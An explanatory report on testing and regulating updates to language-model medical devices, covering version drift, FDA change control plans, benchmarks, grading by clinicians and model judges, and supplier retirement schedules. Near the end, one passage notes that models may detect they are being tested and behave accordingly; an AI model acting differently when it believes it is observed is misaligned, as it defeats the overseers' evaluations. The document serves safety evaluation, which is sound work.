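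A model's output can change with the hardware it runs on. When Suzuki moved an open model to another type of graphics processor, with the same software and settings, 30 of 650 verdicts on identical prompts changed. A second machine with the new processor reproduced those results exactly, so the changes came from the hardware and not from random variation. A manufacturer that runs its own model should therefore record the processor type as part of the configuration.

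### New versions of a model

The best-known study of version changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now outdated. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

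Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had measured behavior rather than ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always output "prime" and the June version nearly always output "not prime", so the test didn't show whether either could tell primes from other numbers. The code mostly failed because the June version put formatting marks around it. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. With the formatting marks removed, the June version's code ran more often than the March version's.

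The objection is a good one on the question of whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but it's less reassuring to a device manufacturer. Suppose a tool uses a language model to record a blood glucose reading and passes the number to a dosing program. If a new version of the model adds formatting marks that the program can't read, the tool stops working, however capable the model is. A screening tool whose answers switched from nearly always "yes" to nearly always "no" would be dangerous whatever the reason for the change.

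The same paper included questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from about 87% to 82%, but about 12% of its answers changed.

Nobody seems to have published a similar case-by-case comparison of clinical answers from successive versions of the current models. Academic publishing is too slow to keep up with new versions. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that suppliers replace model families every six to nine months. By the second quarter of 2026, the average study appeared about 18 months after the release of the newest model it named, and 62% of the randomized trials that named a model had tested a discontinued family. A manufacturer will therefore have to do its own testing to learn how the latest version affects its product.

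Evidence on whether newer versions are more repeatable is mixed. In Suzuki's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 4 of 70 prompts within a day through Anthropic's service, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so on 13. Through Google's developer service, the number of prompts with any difference in output fell from 52 with Gemini 3.6 Flash to 14 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Claude comparison is confounded because the older model ran at a temperature of zero without reasoning first, while the newer one rejected that temperature and usually reasoned. But a manufacturer making the same switch would face the same difference.

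Sometimes a new version changes very little. In a non-medical experiment reported in SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times*, two versions of ChatGPT got similar results overall. Other versions change something that no accuracy test measures. For example, medical disclaimers had almost vanished from models' answers by 2025.

### A better average can hide new failures

The change in a tool's accuracy is the difference between two other numbers:

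new accuracy − old accuracy = share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

A "broken" case is one that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a tool gets 880 of 1,000 test cases right and its update gets 910 right. The update may have fixed 30 cases and broken none, or fixed 90 and broken 60. The two scores are consistent with any number of broken cases from 0 to 90. If the update broke 60 cases, including most of the cases involving pregnant patients, the manufacturer has a serious problem despite the better score.

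Comparing single test runs can make it hard to see what an update changed. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* reports five runs of GPT-3.5 on the same 335 questions, with scores between 201 and 208. Between the fourth and fifth runs, the score rose only from 202 to 206, but the model changed its response to 111 questions. It corrected 24 wrong answers, so it must also have got 20 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A manufacturer that ran the old and new versions of a tool once each might therefore count 20 new errors even if the versions were identical.

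Two models can also have nearly the same average score but very different stability. In the student screening study, the GPT and Gemini models scored 0.734 and 0.739 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. Over ten repeats, the GPT model was inconsistent for 23.6% of the 2,258 students and the Gemini model for 1.5%. Switching from one to the other would count as no change under a plan whose only acceptance criterion is the average score.

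The differences may be smaller in a well-designed tool. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 classifications, so 14 to 20 still differed between runs that looked equally good overall.

Banning every update that introduces an error on a case the old version got right would be a mistake. If the manufacturer keeps the old version to protect 60 patients, it fails the 90 whom the new one would have helped. The FDA accepts a similar tradeoff in its intensive-care alarm example. The more important considerations are which cases the update gets wrong and how badly a wrong answer could hurt those patients.

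### Which changes fit a change control plan

To fit a plan, a change must be specific, describable beforehand, testable and within the device's intended use. The FDA hasn't published a list of language-model changes that meet these conditions. Its guidance for other AI devices suggests roughly the following:

| Change | Does it fit? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded prompt edit, such as requiring a unit after every dose | Yes | The manufacturer can state what will change, rerun its tests and restore the old wording |
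| Updated guideline library | Yes | New editions from named publishers, on topics the tool already covers |
| Different sampling setting within a stated range | Yes | The manufacturer can test both ends of the range |
| Fine-tuning on more data of the same kind | With conditions | Retest everything, including tasks that the new data doesn't concern |
| New version of the same model | With conditions | Full retest, limits on broken cases and the ability to stay on the old version |
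| New or stricter filter | With conditions | Test for useful answers that it blocks as well as harmful ones that it lets through |
| New tool | With conditions | A dose calculator may fit; the power to order drugs probably goes beyond the intended use |
| Open-ended "upgrade to the best model" | No | Nobody can say what will change or which tests would be enough |
| Supplier's unannounced change | No | The manufacturer can't test it before patients are exposed |

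A prompt edit fits a predetermined change control plan because the manufacturer controls it completely. Its effects may not be small, though, and the smoking-cessation study is a reason for caution. The plan has to state the limits on such edits, since "improve the prompt" is about as vague as "improve the algorithm".

A new version of the same model is the difficult case, and probably the most important one. A manufacturer that licenses the model usually can't say which parts of it will change, and the version the manufacturer will want in a year may not exist yet. On a strict reading of the rules, such a change isn't specific enough to include in a predetermined change control plan.

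The guidance lets manufacturers plan for new operating systems, and a plan could treat a new model version similarly. It would name the supplier and model family, require the same inputs and outputs, and set limits on dangerous errors, cases that the new version breaks, and variation between runs. This seems reasonable for a narrow tool, such as one that only records what patients say. It's much weaker for an open-ended diagnostic assistant, because a new model version is far more likely than a new operating system to change the medical advice, and tests can cover only a small part of what users might ask.

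Changing the language model can also cause problems by adding new abilities. The manufacturer of the X-ray program can leave a collapsed-lung function switched off until the FDA has reviewed it. But if a new language model is better at interpreting heart rhythms, users may discover this through the text box, whether or not the manufacturer advertises it. The plan would therefore need tests of both how well the tool does its job and whether it declines the tasks it should.

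Brown and Szewczyk note that the manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, so its wording matters too. A manufacturer that had promised to run its tool at a temperature of zero couldn't do so after moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5, and would probably need a new submission even if the tool had improved. It would do better to promise a result, such as a limit on how often repeated answers differ on anything that affects treatment.

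An "upgrade to the best model" fails for more basic reasons. The best model on a public leaderboard may come from another supplier, respond differently to the same prompt and refuse different questions. It may also not be the best for the tool's task. The manufacturer can still switch, but it would have to assess the particular model then and ask the FDA if necessary.

### The range of controls the FDA is considering

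The FDA discussion paper covers changes the manufacturer makes through software updates or retraining, changes from a model's continuing evolution, and changes made by a foundation model's developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the controls under consideration, which range from documenting the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorization before release. A change control plan is one option for changes the manufacturer can anticipate.

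The device rules already include both ends of this range, but manufacturers lack a way to tell which language-model changes belong where. The FDA asks in Question 22 which changes could stay within the quality system, and asks separately about suppliers' changes. Innolitics reports that the FDA also suggests a modified device could be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities" as the original. According to Covington, the evidence for a change could depend on the device's risk, but the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require.

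The measurements suggest that it would often be wrong to sort changes by component, requiring only a record for prompt edits and authorization for new models, though this would be easy to administer. Reducing a model's reasoning is a one-line change of settings, yet it tripled the number of unstable verdicts from GPT-6 Luna, and switching to a new model version may sometimes change a tool's behaviour much less.

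It would make more sense to sort changes by their measured effect and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. But nobody knows the effect until someone tests the change, and the manufacturer, which would normally do the testing, has an interest in finding that the change is minor. The FDA would probably have to set minimum tests even for changes that the manufacturer only records. Lenz thinks the quality system rules may also need updating.

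## Testing a new version before it replaces the old one

Nobody can list all the questions that patients and clinicians will ask a language-model tool, or all the acceptable answers, whereas a set of X-rays can cover an X-ray classifier's whole task. The manufacturer's modification protocol therefore has to specify tests on a sample, and the manufacturer has to explain why that sample is good enough. The FDA discussion paper is mainly about a tool's first authorization, but the agency suggests that later versions could face the same tests.

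### The risk grid

The FDA would decide how much testing a function needs from how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It divides independence into four levels: information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score; information that does; action under a clinician's supervision; and fully autonomous action. The harm ranges from limited to severe. The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, include these:

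| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| The tool advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| The tool acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. The agency is also considering whether a tool is riskier when it is used by patients, who may be less able to judge an answer, or by generalists instead of specialists. Arnold & Porter notes that a long conversation may begin with general information and gradually become directive. Sending too many people to hospital also counts as a harm.

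Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. But independence is only a rough substitute for probability, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the tool makes errors and whether its supervisor notices them. Given the experiments on automation bias, a supervised tool may sometimes be nearly as risky as an autonomous one.

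An update can also change a tool's position on the grid even if its stated purpose stays the same. For example, a tool becomes more directive if its output changes from explanations of what insulin does to instructions for patients to change their dose. The manufacturer should therefore check the tool's position again before deciding how much testing the update needs.

Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified what evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions relate to device Classes I to III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for objective criteria and worked examples because manufacturers might otherwise describe similar products differently. This seems right, especially since a manufacturer has an obvious reason to describe its product as less directive.

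The Chamber also worries that a small difference in a tool's position could bring a much larger regulatory burden, so companies would design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. Some sharp boundaries are unavoidable, since a tool either needs a prospective study or doesn't. But the FDA could make most of them matter less by increasing the number of test cases gradually as the risk rises.

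The Chamber's third objection is to treating every patient-facing tool as riskier. It contrasts a tool that gives patients information to discuss at a later visit with one that recommends changing a medication immediately. The distinction is fair, but patients may act on the information before the visit, so a manufacturer that relies on the visit as a safeguard should have to show that patients wait until then to act.

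### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean large-scale testing without patients, with well-defined, repeatable tests. It proposes ten elements, and each manufacturer would choose among them based on its tool's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Missed, slow or unnecessary escalation; false reassurance |
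| Safety | Staying within scope | Jailbreaks, emotional manipulation, drift during long conversations; needless refusals |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions or special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analyzing information | Missing follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
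| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Wrong doses for a patient's weight or kidney function; wrong units; implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Unclear or coercive language; encouraging automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or literacy levels |
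| Agentic conduct | Multi-step tasks | Unsafe plans; unnoticed tool errors; irreversible steps without a person's approval |

The last element applies only to tools that plan and carry out several steps themselves.

The law firm WSGR thinks scores for the foundation model alone are unlikely to be enough, because the FDA would evaluate the finished device. If a supplier announces that its new model does better on a medical exam, a manufacturer has a reason to try the model, but the manufacturer still has to test its own tool with that model inside.

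The Chamber dislikes the FDA's use of "competency" for the approach as a whole because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test the specific tasks a tool performs. The two approaches may not differ much in practice, since the FDA would choose the elements to fit each tool's intended use. The objection is stronger against a common exam for all manufacturers, which Innolitics likes because reviewers could compare scores between submissions. A high score for clinical knowledge is weak evidence that a chart summarizer won't leave out an allergy. The FDA is open to manufacturers' own tests as well as published ones, and a sensible protocol would probably use both.

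Lenz thinks the FDA's next step, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, is essentially a new name for the verification and validation that device manufacturers already do. AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, took a similar position after the FDA's 2024 committee meeting, arguing that the agency already had the tools it needed. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the American College of Radiology disagreed and asked for updated pathways.

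### Clinical confirmation

Even a good benchmark may not reveal how a tool performs with real users. The FDA therefore lists five ways to confirm the results, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation. The manufacturer runs the tool on stored inputs from real patients, and may add synthetic cases where there is too little data.
2. Shadow deployment. The tool runs in a working clinic, but its output doesn't affect anyone's care.
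3. Standardized patient interactions. Trained actors present defined cases to the tool.
4. Clinician adjudication. Independent clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases against criteria set beforehand.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

A manufacturer can combine testing methods, and the FDA doesn't think every device needs a prospective study. For updates, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues suggest in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) that a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. They think a broad, high-risk change that is hard to reverse needs a prospective evaluation in the clinic.

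Shadow deployment looks especially useful for updates. The clinic keeps using the old version while the new one processes the same inputs without displaying its answers, so the manufacturer can compare both versions' answers to each input. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when such evidence would be sufficient.

Replaying recorded inputs works much less well for a tool that holds conversations. In *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), Giese, a partner at Innolitics, explains that the tool's reply affects what the user says next, so a manufacturer can't replay an old conversation through a new version. The manufacturer could still give the new version the first part of a recorded conversation and grade its next reply. This would catch a missed emergency in that reply, but not a conversation that goes wrong over ten turns.

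Giese's main example is Limbic, whose voice therapist is on the market under an FDA pilot. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry each had a session with a licensed therapist, a language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or one of the same models inside Limbic's software. That software screens the patient's messages, writes a tightly constrained prompt and checks each reply. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. On a standard scale of therapists' competence, the models averaged 4.5 inside Limbic's software and 3.2 alone. The four models' scores were also much closer together inside the software.

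Giese suggests that a manufacturer could use a study like this to support a change control plan. The manufacturer would then learn how a change of model would affect its product before it needs to make one. But 227 sessions divided among the therapists and eight model set-ups come to about 25 each, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between models. The volunteers had also said they weren't at risk of harming themselves, so the study couldn't test how the models would handle the most dangerous conversations. The manufacturer will also eventually want to use a model that wasn't among the four tested.

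Randomized trials also tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that the median trial that named a model had tested one released 21 months earlier. They attribute this mainly to researchers choosing discontinued models, since trials of models still under development were no further behind than other studies. Like Giese, they suggest designing trials in which the model is a replaceable component.

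### A worked update

Suppose a manufacturer wants to move its tool to a new version of the same model. A protocol that follows the recommendations of Abou Mrad and colleagues fairly closely might have these steps:

1. Freeze the new configuration and set the pass marks.
2. Rerun every test that has a fixed right answer, such as dose arithmetic.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, which the developers have never seen.
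4. Have independent graders mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Compare the totals, then examine the failures.
6. Carry out clinical confirmation if the risk calls for it.
7. Release the update, or record that it failed.

At step 4, the graders mark 1,000 cases:

| | New version acceptable | New version unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version acceptable | 880 | 40 | 920 |
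| Old version unacceptable | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 45 failures and breaks 40 successes, a net gain of 5 cases, or 0.5 percentage points. The standard error depends mostly on the 85 cases in which the two versions got different marks:

√(45 + 40 − (45 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0092, or 0.92 points

The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.92, or about −1.3 to +2.3 points. If the manufacturer had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the interval would have widened to about −1.8 to +2.8 points.

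The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better. A manufacturer may only need to show that it isn't much worse. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes if the interval rules out a drop larger than a margin chosen beforehand. With a margin of 3 points, this update passes easily.

An update that fixed 37 cases and broke 48 would also pass, because the low end of its confidence interval would be −2.9 points, just inside the 3-point margin. The margin therefore needs a clinical justification. If the tool answers 100,000 questions a year, a true loss of 3 points would mean 3,000 more unacceptable answers.

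The manufacturer then has to find out which 40 answers the update broke. Suppose 30 of them only leave out the date of a guideline, but the other 10 tell a patient with a possible heart attack to wait for an appointment. If 100 of the 1,000 cases are emergencies and the update fixed none of the old version's errors on them, its score on emergencies has fallen by 10 points, with an interval of about 4 to 16. The update should not be released, even though its overall score went up.

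The protocol should set separate limits for dangerous errors and for the most important groups of patients. It should name these groups in advance, because anyone who looks at enough groups will find one where, just by chance, the results look worse. The manufacturer can investigate an unexpected pattern with new cases.

Some of the 40 answers may also reflect ordinary variation between runs. Running both versions several times on each case would help separate that variation from the effect of the update.

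### Rare harms

A tool can pass every test case and still have a serious problem. If it fails in a share *p* of emergencies, the chance that it handles *n* independent emergencies without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a test with no failures.

After 200 emergency cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In a service that handles 10,000 emergencies a year, that would mean about 150 failures a year. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,700 cases in total if one failed.

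Detecting a change in a rare harm takes even more test cases. If an update doubled the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the manufacturer would need more than 20,000 emergencies to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few manufacturers could test that many for each new version if clinicians had to mark every answer.

The cases are also hard to collect. If emergencies make up 1% of conversations, a random sample would need 300,000 conversations to include 3,000 emergencies, so the manufacturer has to search for emergency conversations or write them. The FDA asks how manufacturers should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. And 3,000 rewordings of 30 scenarios aren't 3,000 independent cases. If the tool fails whenever a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, and none of the 30 scenarios includes that, more rewordings won't reveal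 the failure.

Some of the protection against the rarest harms probably has to come from the tool's design. For example, UpDoc limits each dose adjustment to 20% by default. This limit applies however badly the language model misinterprets the patient, and an engineer can test it directly. Lenz expects sample sizes to be a challenge in clinical confirmation too, and the FDA has asked for advice on how to set them.

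### Why the original version must remain the comparator

A language-model tool, like an X-ray program, can lose accuracy over several updates even when each one passes a non-inferiority test against the previous version. Suppose an update fixes 37 of 1,000 test cases and breaks 47. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −2.8 to +0.8 points, so the update passes a test that allows a loss of less than 3 points. If the next four updates do the same, accuracy falls from 92% to 87% without a failed test.

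The second of these updates would already fail if it were compared with the original version, because the 2-point loss would have an interval reaching to about −3.8, assuming the two versions disagreed on about as many cases. Most real updates presumably don't make a tool worse, but a manufacturer may accept a small loss for a commercial reason, such as a cheaper model, and the same reason could apply again next year.

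Comparing the new version with the previous one also matters, and the FDA's guidance on change control plans calls for it. If one update raises the tool's score to 97% and the next lowers it to 92%, the tool is no worse than the version the FDA authorized, but current patients get a tool that scores 5 points lower than the one it replaced.

The supplier may retire the original language model, so the manufacturer should save its answers to a large set of cases while it is still available. Some of these cases should stay unopened until they're needed. Graders should mark the old answers again alongside the new ones, since clinical standards and graders' habits may have changed. Saved answers don't help much with testing long conversations, and once the original is retired, the manufacturer can't get its answers to new cases.

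Testing every update on the same cases makes the results less reliable, because developers learn from earlier results. A manufacturer that updates its tool every month would need a steady supply of new cases, or a rule that developers learn only whether a version passed.

### Who grades the answers

All these calculations depend on being able to tell an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one. When no single answer is correct, the FDA suggests comparing a tool with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It expects the graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

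Clinicians often disagree when they judge an AI tool's output. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Several clinicians should therefore grade each answer separately before discussing it. If they disagree about whether a note includes an emergency instruction, someone has made a mistake, but differing views on whether the note is complete enough may all be defensible.

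Reviewing the answers also takes a long time. If the manufacturer runs the old and new versions three times each on 1,000 cases, and three clinicians each spend two minutes on every answer, one update requires 600 hours of clinician time.

Many developers use a language-model judge, a model that grades another system's answers against written criteria. Innolitics suggests having people grade perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and using those grades to set up a judge for the rest. The FDA hasn't ruled this out, and says its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

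Abou Mrad and colleagues collected measurements of how well judges do in medicine:

| The judge's task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell an intact clinical note from one with a fact removed | Little better than chance, across eight judge designs |
| Pass or fail a pediatric tool's answers | Passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians rated unsafe |
| Separate complete from incomplete answers to patients | Near chance |
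| Replace an expert panel in choosing between clinical texts | A different choice in 41.7% of comparisons |
| Confirm suspected errors by three commercial note-writing tools | 9.3% or 79.0% confirmed, depending on the judge's instructions |

Judges are better at some tasks than others. The eight designs in the first row detected added or altered facts well, and checking each fact in the transcript against the note partly restored a judge's ability to find omissions. In the pediatric study, the judges agreed with physicians when asked to rate safety on a scale, but did badly with a pass/fail prompt. Many of these results come from preprints, and newer judges may do better. But a manufacturer can't assume a judge is reliable without testing it on the specific task.

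A judge that tends to miss one kind of error can change the result of the test. In the worked example, 30 of the 40 broken answers left something out. If a judge noticed only half of these omissions and graded everything else correctly, the update would appear to fix 45 cases and break 25. Its apparent gain would be 2 points instead of 0.5, and the interval would no longer include zero, so the manufacturer would conclude that the new version was better.

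A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss the unsafe ones. Innolitics' method checks judges against acceptance rates above 95%. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time but detects none of the unsafe notes. The protocol should therefore set a minimum for the share of unsafe answers that the judge detects, and clinicians should also review a random sample of the answers it passes.

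In the pediatric study, panels of different models came no closer to the physicians' ratings than the best single judge did. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the physicians, so judges that agree may share the same error. Models also tend to favor text from their own model family, so a manufacturer whose tool runs on Claude should at least avoid using Claude as the only judge.

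The judge is also no longer independent if the manufacturer uses it during development. A team that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may be selecting for errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study of a prompt meant to reduce unsafe overconfidence. One judge's scores showed an improvement of 24.7 points and those of a judge from another model family showed 13.1, but the prompt reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend never relying on a judge alone as evidence for a change it helped to select. For updates under a change control plan, they want the manufacturer to document an independent clinical evaluation. One of them co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI.

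This would be expensive, and a compromise may be reasonable for low-risk tools. The judge could grade the full set while clinicians grade all the emergencies, all the cases in which the versions differ and a random sample of the rest. In the worked update, clinicians would grade 85 disagreements, up to 100 emergencies and perhaps 200 others. The judge would still decide which cases count as disagreements, so the random sample would have to be large enough to estimate how many it missed.

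*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have told the FDA that the companies making these tools are best equipped to evaluate them and should be responsible for their safety and performance. The groups are right that a clinic usually can't see the prompt or run the old and new versions side by side. But the manufacturer can pay for the test and be responsible for the result without grading its own product. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep hidden test sets, run part of the testing or supply the graders.

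### How a benchmark can mislead

The FDA names three weaknesses of public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and a poor match to the patients who will use the tool.

Contamination means that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. It is a particular problem for updates, because the new model may have trained on a benchmark that appeared online after the old model's training ended. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases have leaked, and the new version answers all of them correctly because it memorized them, when it would otherwise have got 92 right. Its score rises by 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the gain in the worked update. Hidden test cases prevent this only if they stay private, so a manufacturer that sends them through a supplier's service should make sure the supplier won't keep them for training.

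A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model does very well on it. If the old version already gets 995 of 1,000 cases right, the new version has almost no room to show an improvement. The test can still reveal a decline, so it may be worth keeping as a check on old abilities, but a manufacturer shouldn't use it as the main evidence that a new version is ready.

The most common problem is probably that test cases don't match what patients write. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty*, warns that AI devices often do well in testing but are less reliable on patients whose data differ from the development data. Physicians tend to write test cases in complete sentences that include the relevant facts, while patients may leave out a drug they take or mention the worst symptom last. Stored inputs from the tool's users are therefore valuable, though they will underrepresent people who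 gave up on the old version because it didn't understand them.

Models may also detect that they are being tested, and some have produced text during evaluations suggesting that they might be in a test. Nobody seems to have measured whether this changes the clinical advice a model gives. Shadow deployment offers some protection because the new version receives the same inputs from real patients as it would after release.

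## When the model supplier makes the change

These tests all assume that the manufacturer has the new version before patients use it, and can keep the old one if the new one fails. A manufacturer that rents its language model from a supplier can't count on either. The supplier decides when to release a version, tighten a filter or switch a model off, and it makes those decisions mainly with customers in mind who don't make medical devices. The manufacturer is still responsible for what its device tells patients after a change.

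In Question 24 of its discussion paper, the FDA asks which contractual arrangements and technical controls would let a manufacturer detect and respond to a supplier's updates, according to Covington. The agency has not proposed any duty for suppliers.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A manufacturer's first defense is version pinning, which means fixing the tool to one version of the model so that it doesn't automatically move to a newer one. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-5 under an undated name, "gpt-5", and a dated one, "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An undated name can later point to a different version. OpenAI has released two dated versions of a small speech-transcription model, from March and December 2025, and lists the model's undated name with the December version. A voice tool that used the undated name has therefore probably changed models without anyone editing its code.

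Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it, after which requests to that version fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and three for specialized variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 got six months' notice, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three, and OpenAI gives no reason for the difference.

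In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months' notice for some older Claude models, but every retirement date it has set since December 2025 came 60 to 62 days after the notice. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, such as September 22, 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. These dates are more useful for planning than the 60-day minimum.

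The same model can also have different retirement dates on different services. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, and Google sets its own for the version of Claude it manages, so Anthropic's dates don't apply to either. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud host, gives 14 days' notice by default, though it may follow the developer's schedule for commercial models such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

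A host may replace a model instead of switching it off. According to Intertwine Systems' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from March 9, 2026, three weeks before their retirement. For a medical device, this is worse than a shutdown, which users would notice, because the tool keeps working with a model that the manufacturer may never have tested.

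Suppliers' shutdown notices can be hard to interpret. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer using the dated version of GPT-5 mini in a live product asked whether the undated name would still work after the dated version shut down. OpenAI's shutdown list gives December 11, 2026, for both, while the customer's notice gave December 10.

### A timeline for one device

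Suppose a manufacturer began building a tool with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the date in the version's name. It spent six months on development and testing, and the FDA then took 85 days to clear the tool, the same time it took to clear UpDoc. The first, fourth and last dates below come from OpenAI, and the others follow from these assumptions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Date of the GPT-5 version; development begins |
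| February 7, 2026 | Manufacturer files a 510(k) |
| May 3, 2026 | FDA clears the tool |
| June 11, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-5 |
| September 17, 2026 | Last day to file for a successor, if the review again takes 85 days |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5 shuts down |

The version lasts 491 days, but the cleared tool can use it for only 222 of them. The manufacturer learns of the retirement 39 days after clearance. It then has 98 days to choose a new model, adapt the prompt, run the tests and write the submission, which is tight but possible. The 600 hours of grading in the earlier example would take three clinicians five full weeks each.

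With shorter notice, the manufacturer can't wait for the announcement:

| Model | Notice | Days left for testing before an 85-day review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 183 days | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 days | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | None; the review would end 25 days too late |

Other reviews could easily take longer, since UpDoc's manufacturer submitted no clinical study.

A manufacturer can start testing a successor before the retirement notice arrives if the successor is already available. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Sonnet 5.5 was probably released two days earlier, since Anthropic's earliest retirement dates appear to fall a year after each release. Before then, a manufacturer could have moved to a model older than Sonnet 5.5, but it would have had to migrate again sooner.

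The manufacturer doesn't need a new clearance if it can justify treating the change as minor, or if a change control plan covers the new version. In either case, it would have all 183 days for testing. But a manufacturer that wrote a plan for GPT-5 in early 2026 would have had trouble describing GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI now recommends as the replacement.

If the new version fails its tests, the manufacturer normally records the failure and patients keep the old version. After December 11 the old version will be unavailable, so the manufacturer will have to withdraw the product or find another model. Withdrawal can also harm patients who have come to depend on the tool for their insulin doses. The manufacturer will therefore be strongly tempted to accept a borderline result, which is another reason to set the acceptance criteria before the notice arrives.

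A tool that uses several models has several deadlines. If this tool also uses OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe speech, the manufacturer has to replace Whisper by February 26, 2027, 11 weeks after GPT-5 shuts down, and retest the whole tool.

### What can change behind a pinned name

A silent change is one that the supplier or host makes without telling the manufacturer or the clinic. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of an AI risk framework for the financial industry, warns that such changes can undermine testing when customers can't pin a model version and aren't notified of changes. Pinning helps a good deal, but it mainly fixes which model answers, and other things can also affect the answer.

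Anthropic defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests that an active model might. It doesn't specify on its retirement page what those updates could include. A manufacturer should ask, because an update that only speeds up the service is very different from one that changes the model's advice.

Filters are another gap, because a supplier can change them without changing the model's name. A supplier that discovers a new way people can misuse its models has good reason to block it immediately for every customer, without publishing the details. The new filter may also block legitimate medical questions.

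Suzuki compared the same model on two services and found that hosting can matter as well. A few of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts differed from one day to the next, and nobody outside Google can easily tell whether Google changed something overnight or the model varied on its own.

The supplier may also change the interface that the manufacturer's software uses to call the model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026. A manufacturer that promised the FDA it would run Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of zero can keep that promise only on an older version of the interface, so it has to pin the interface version as well as the model.

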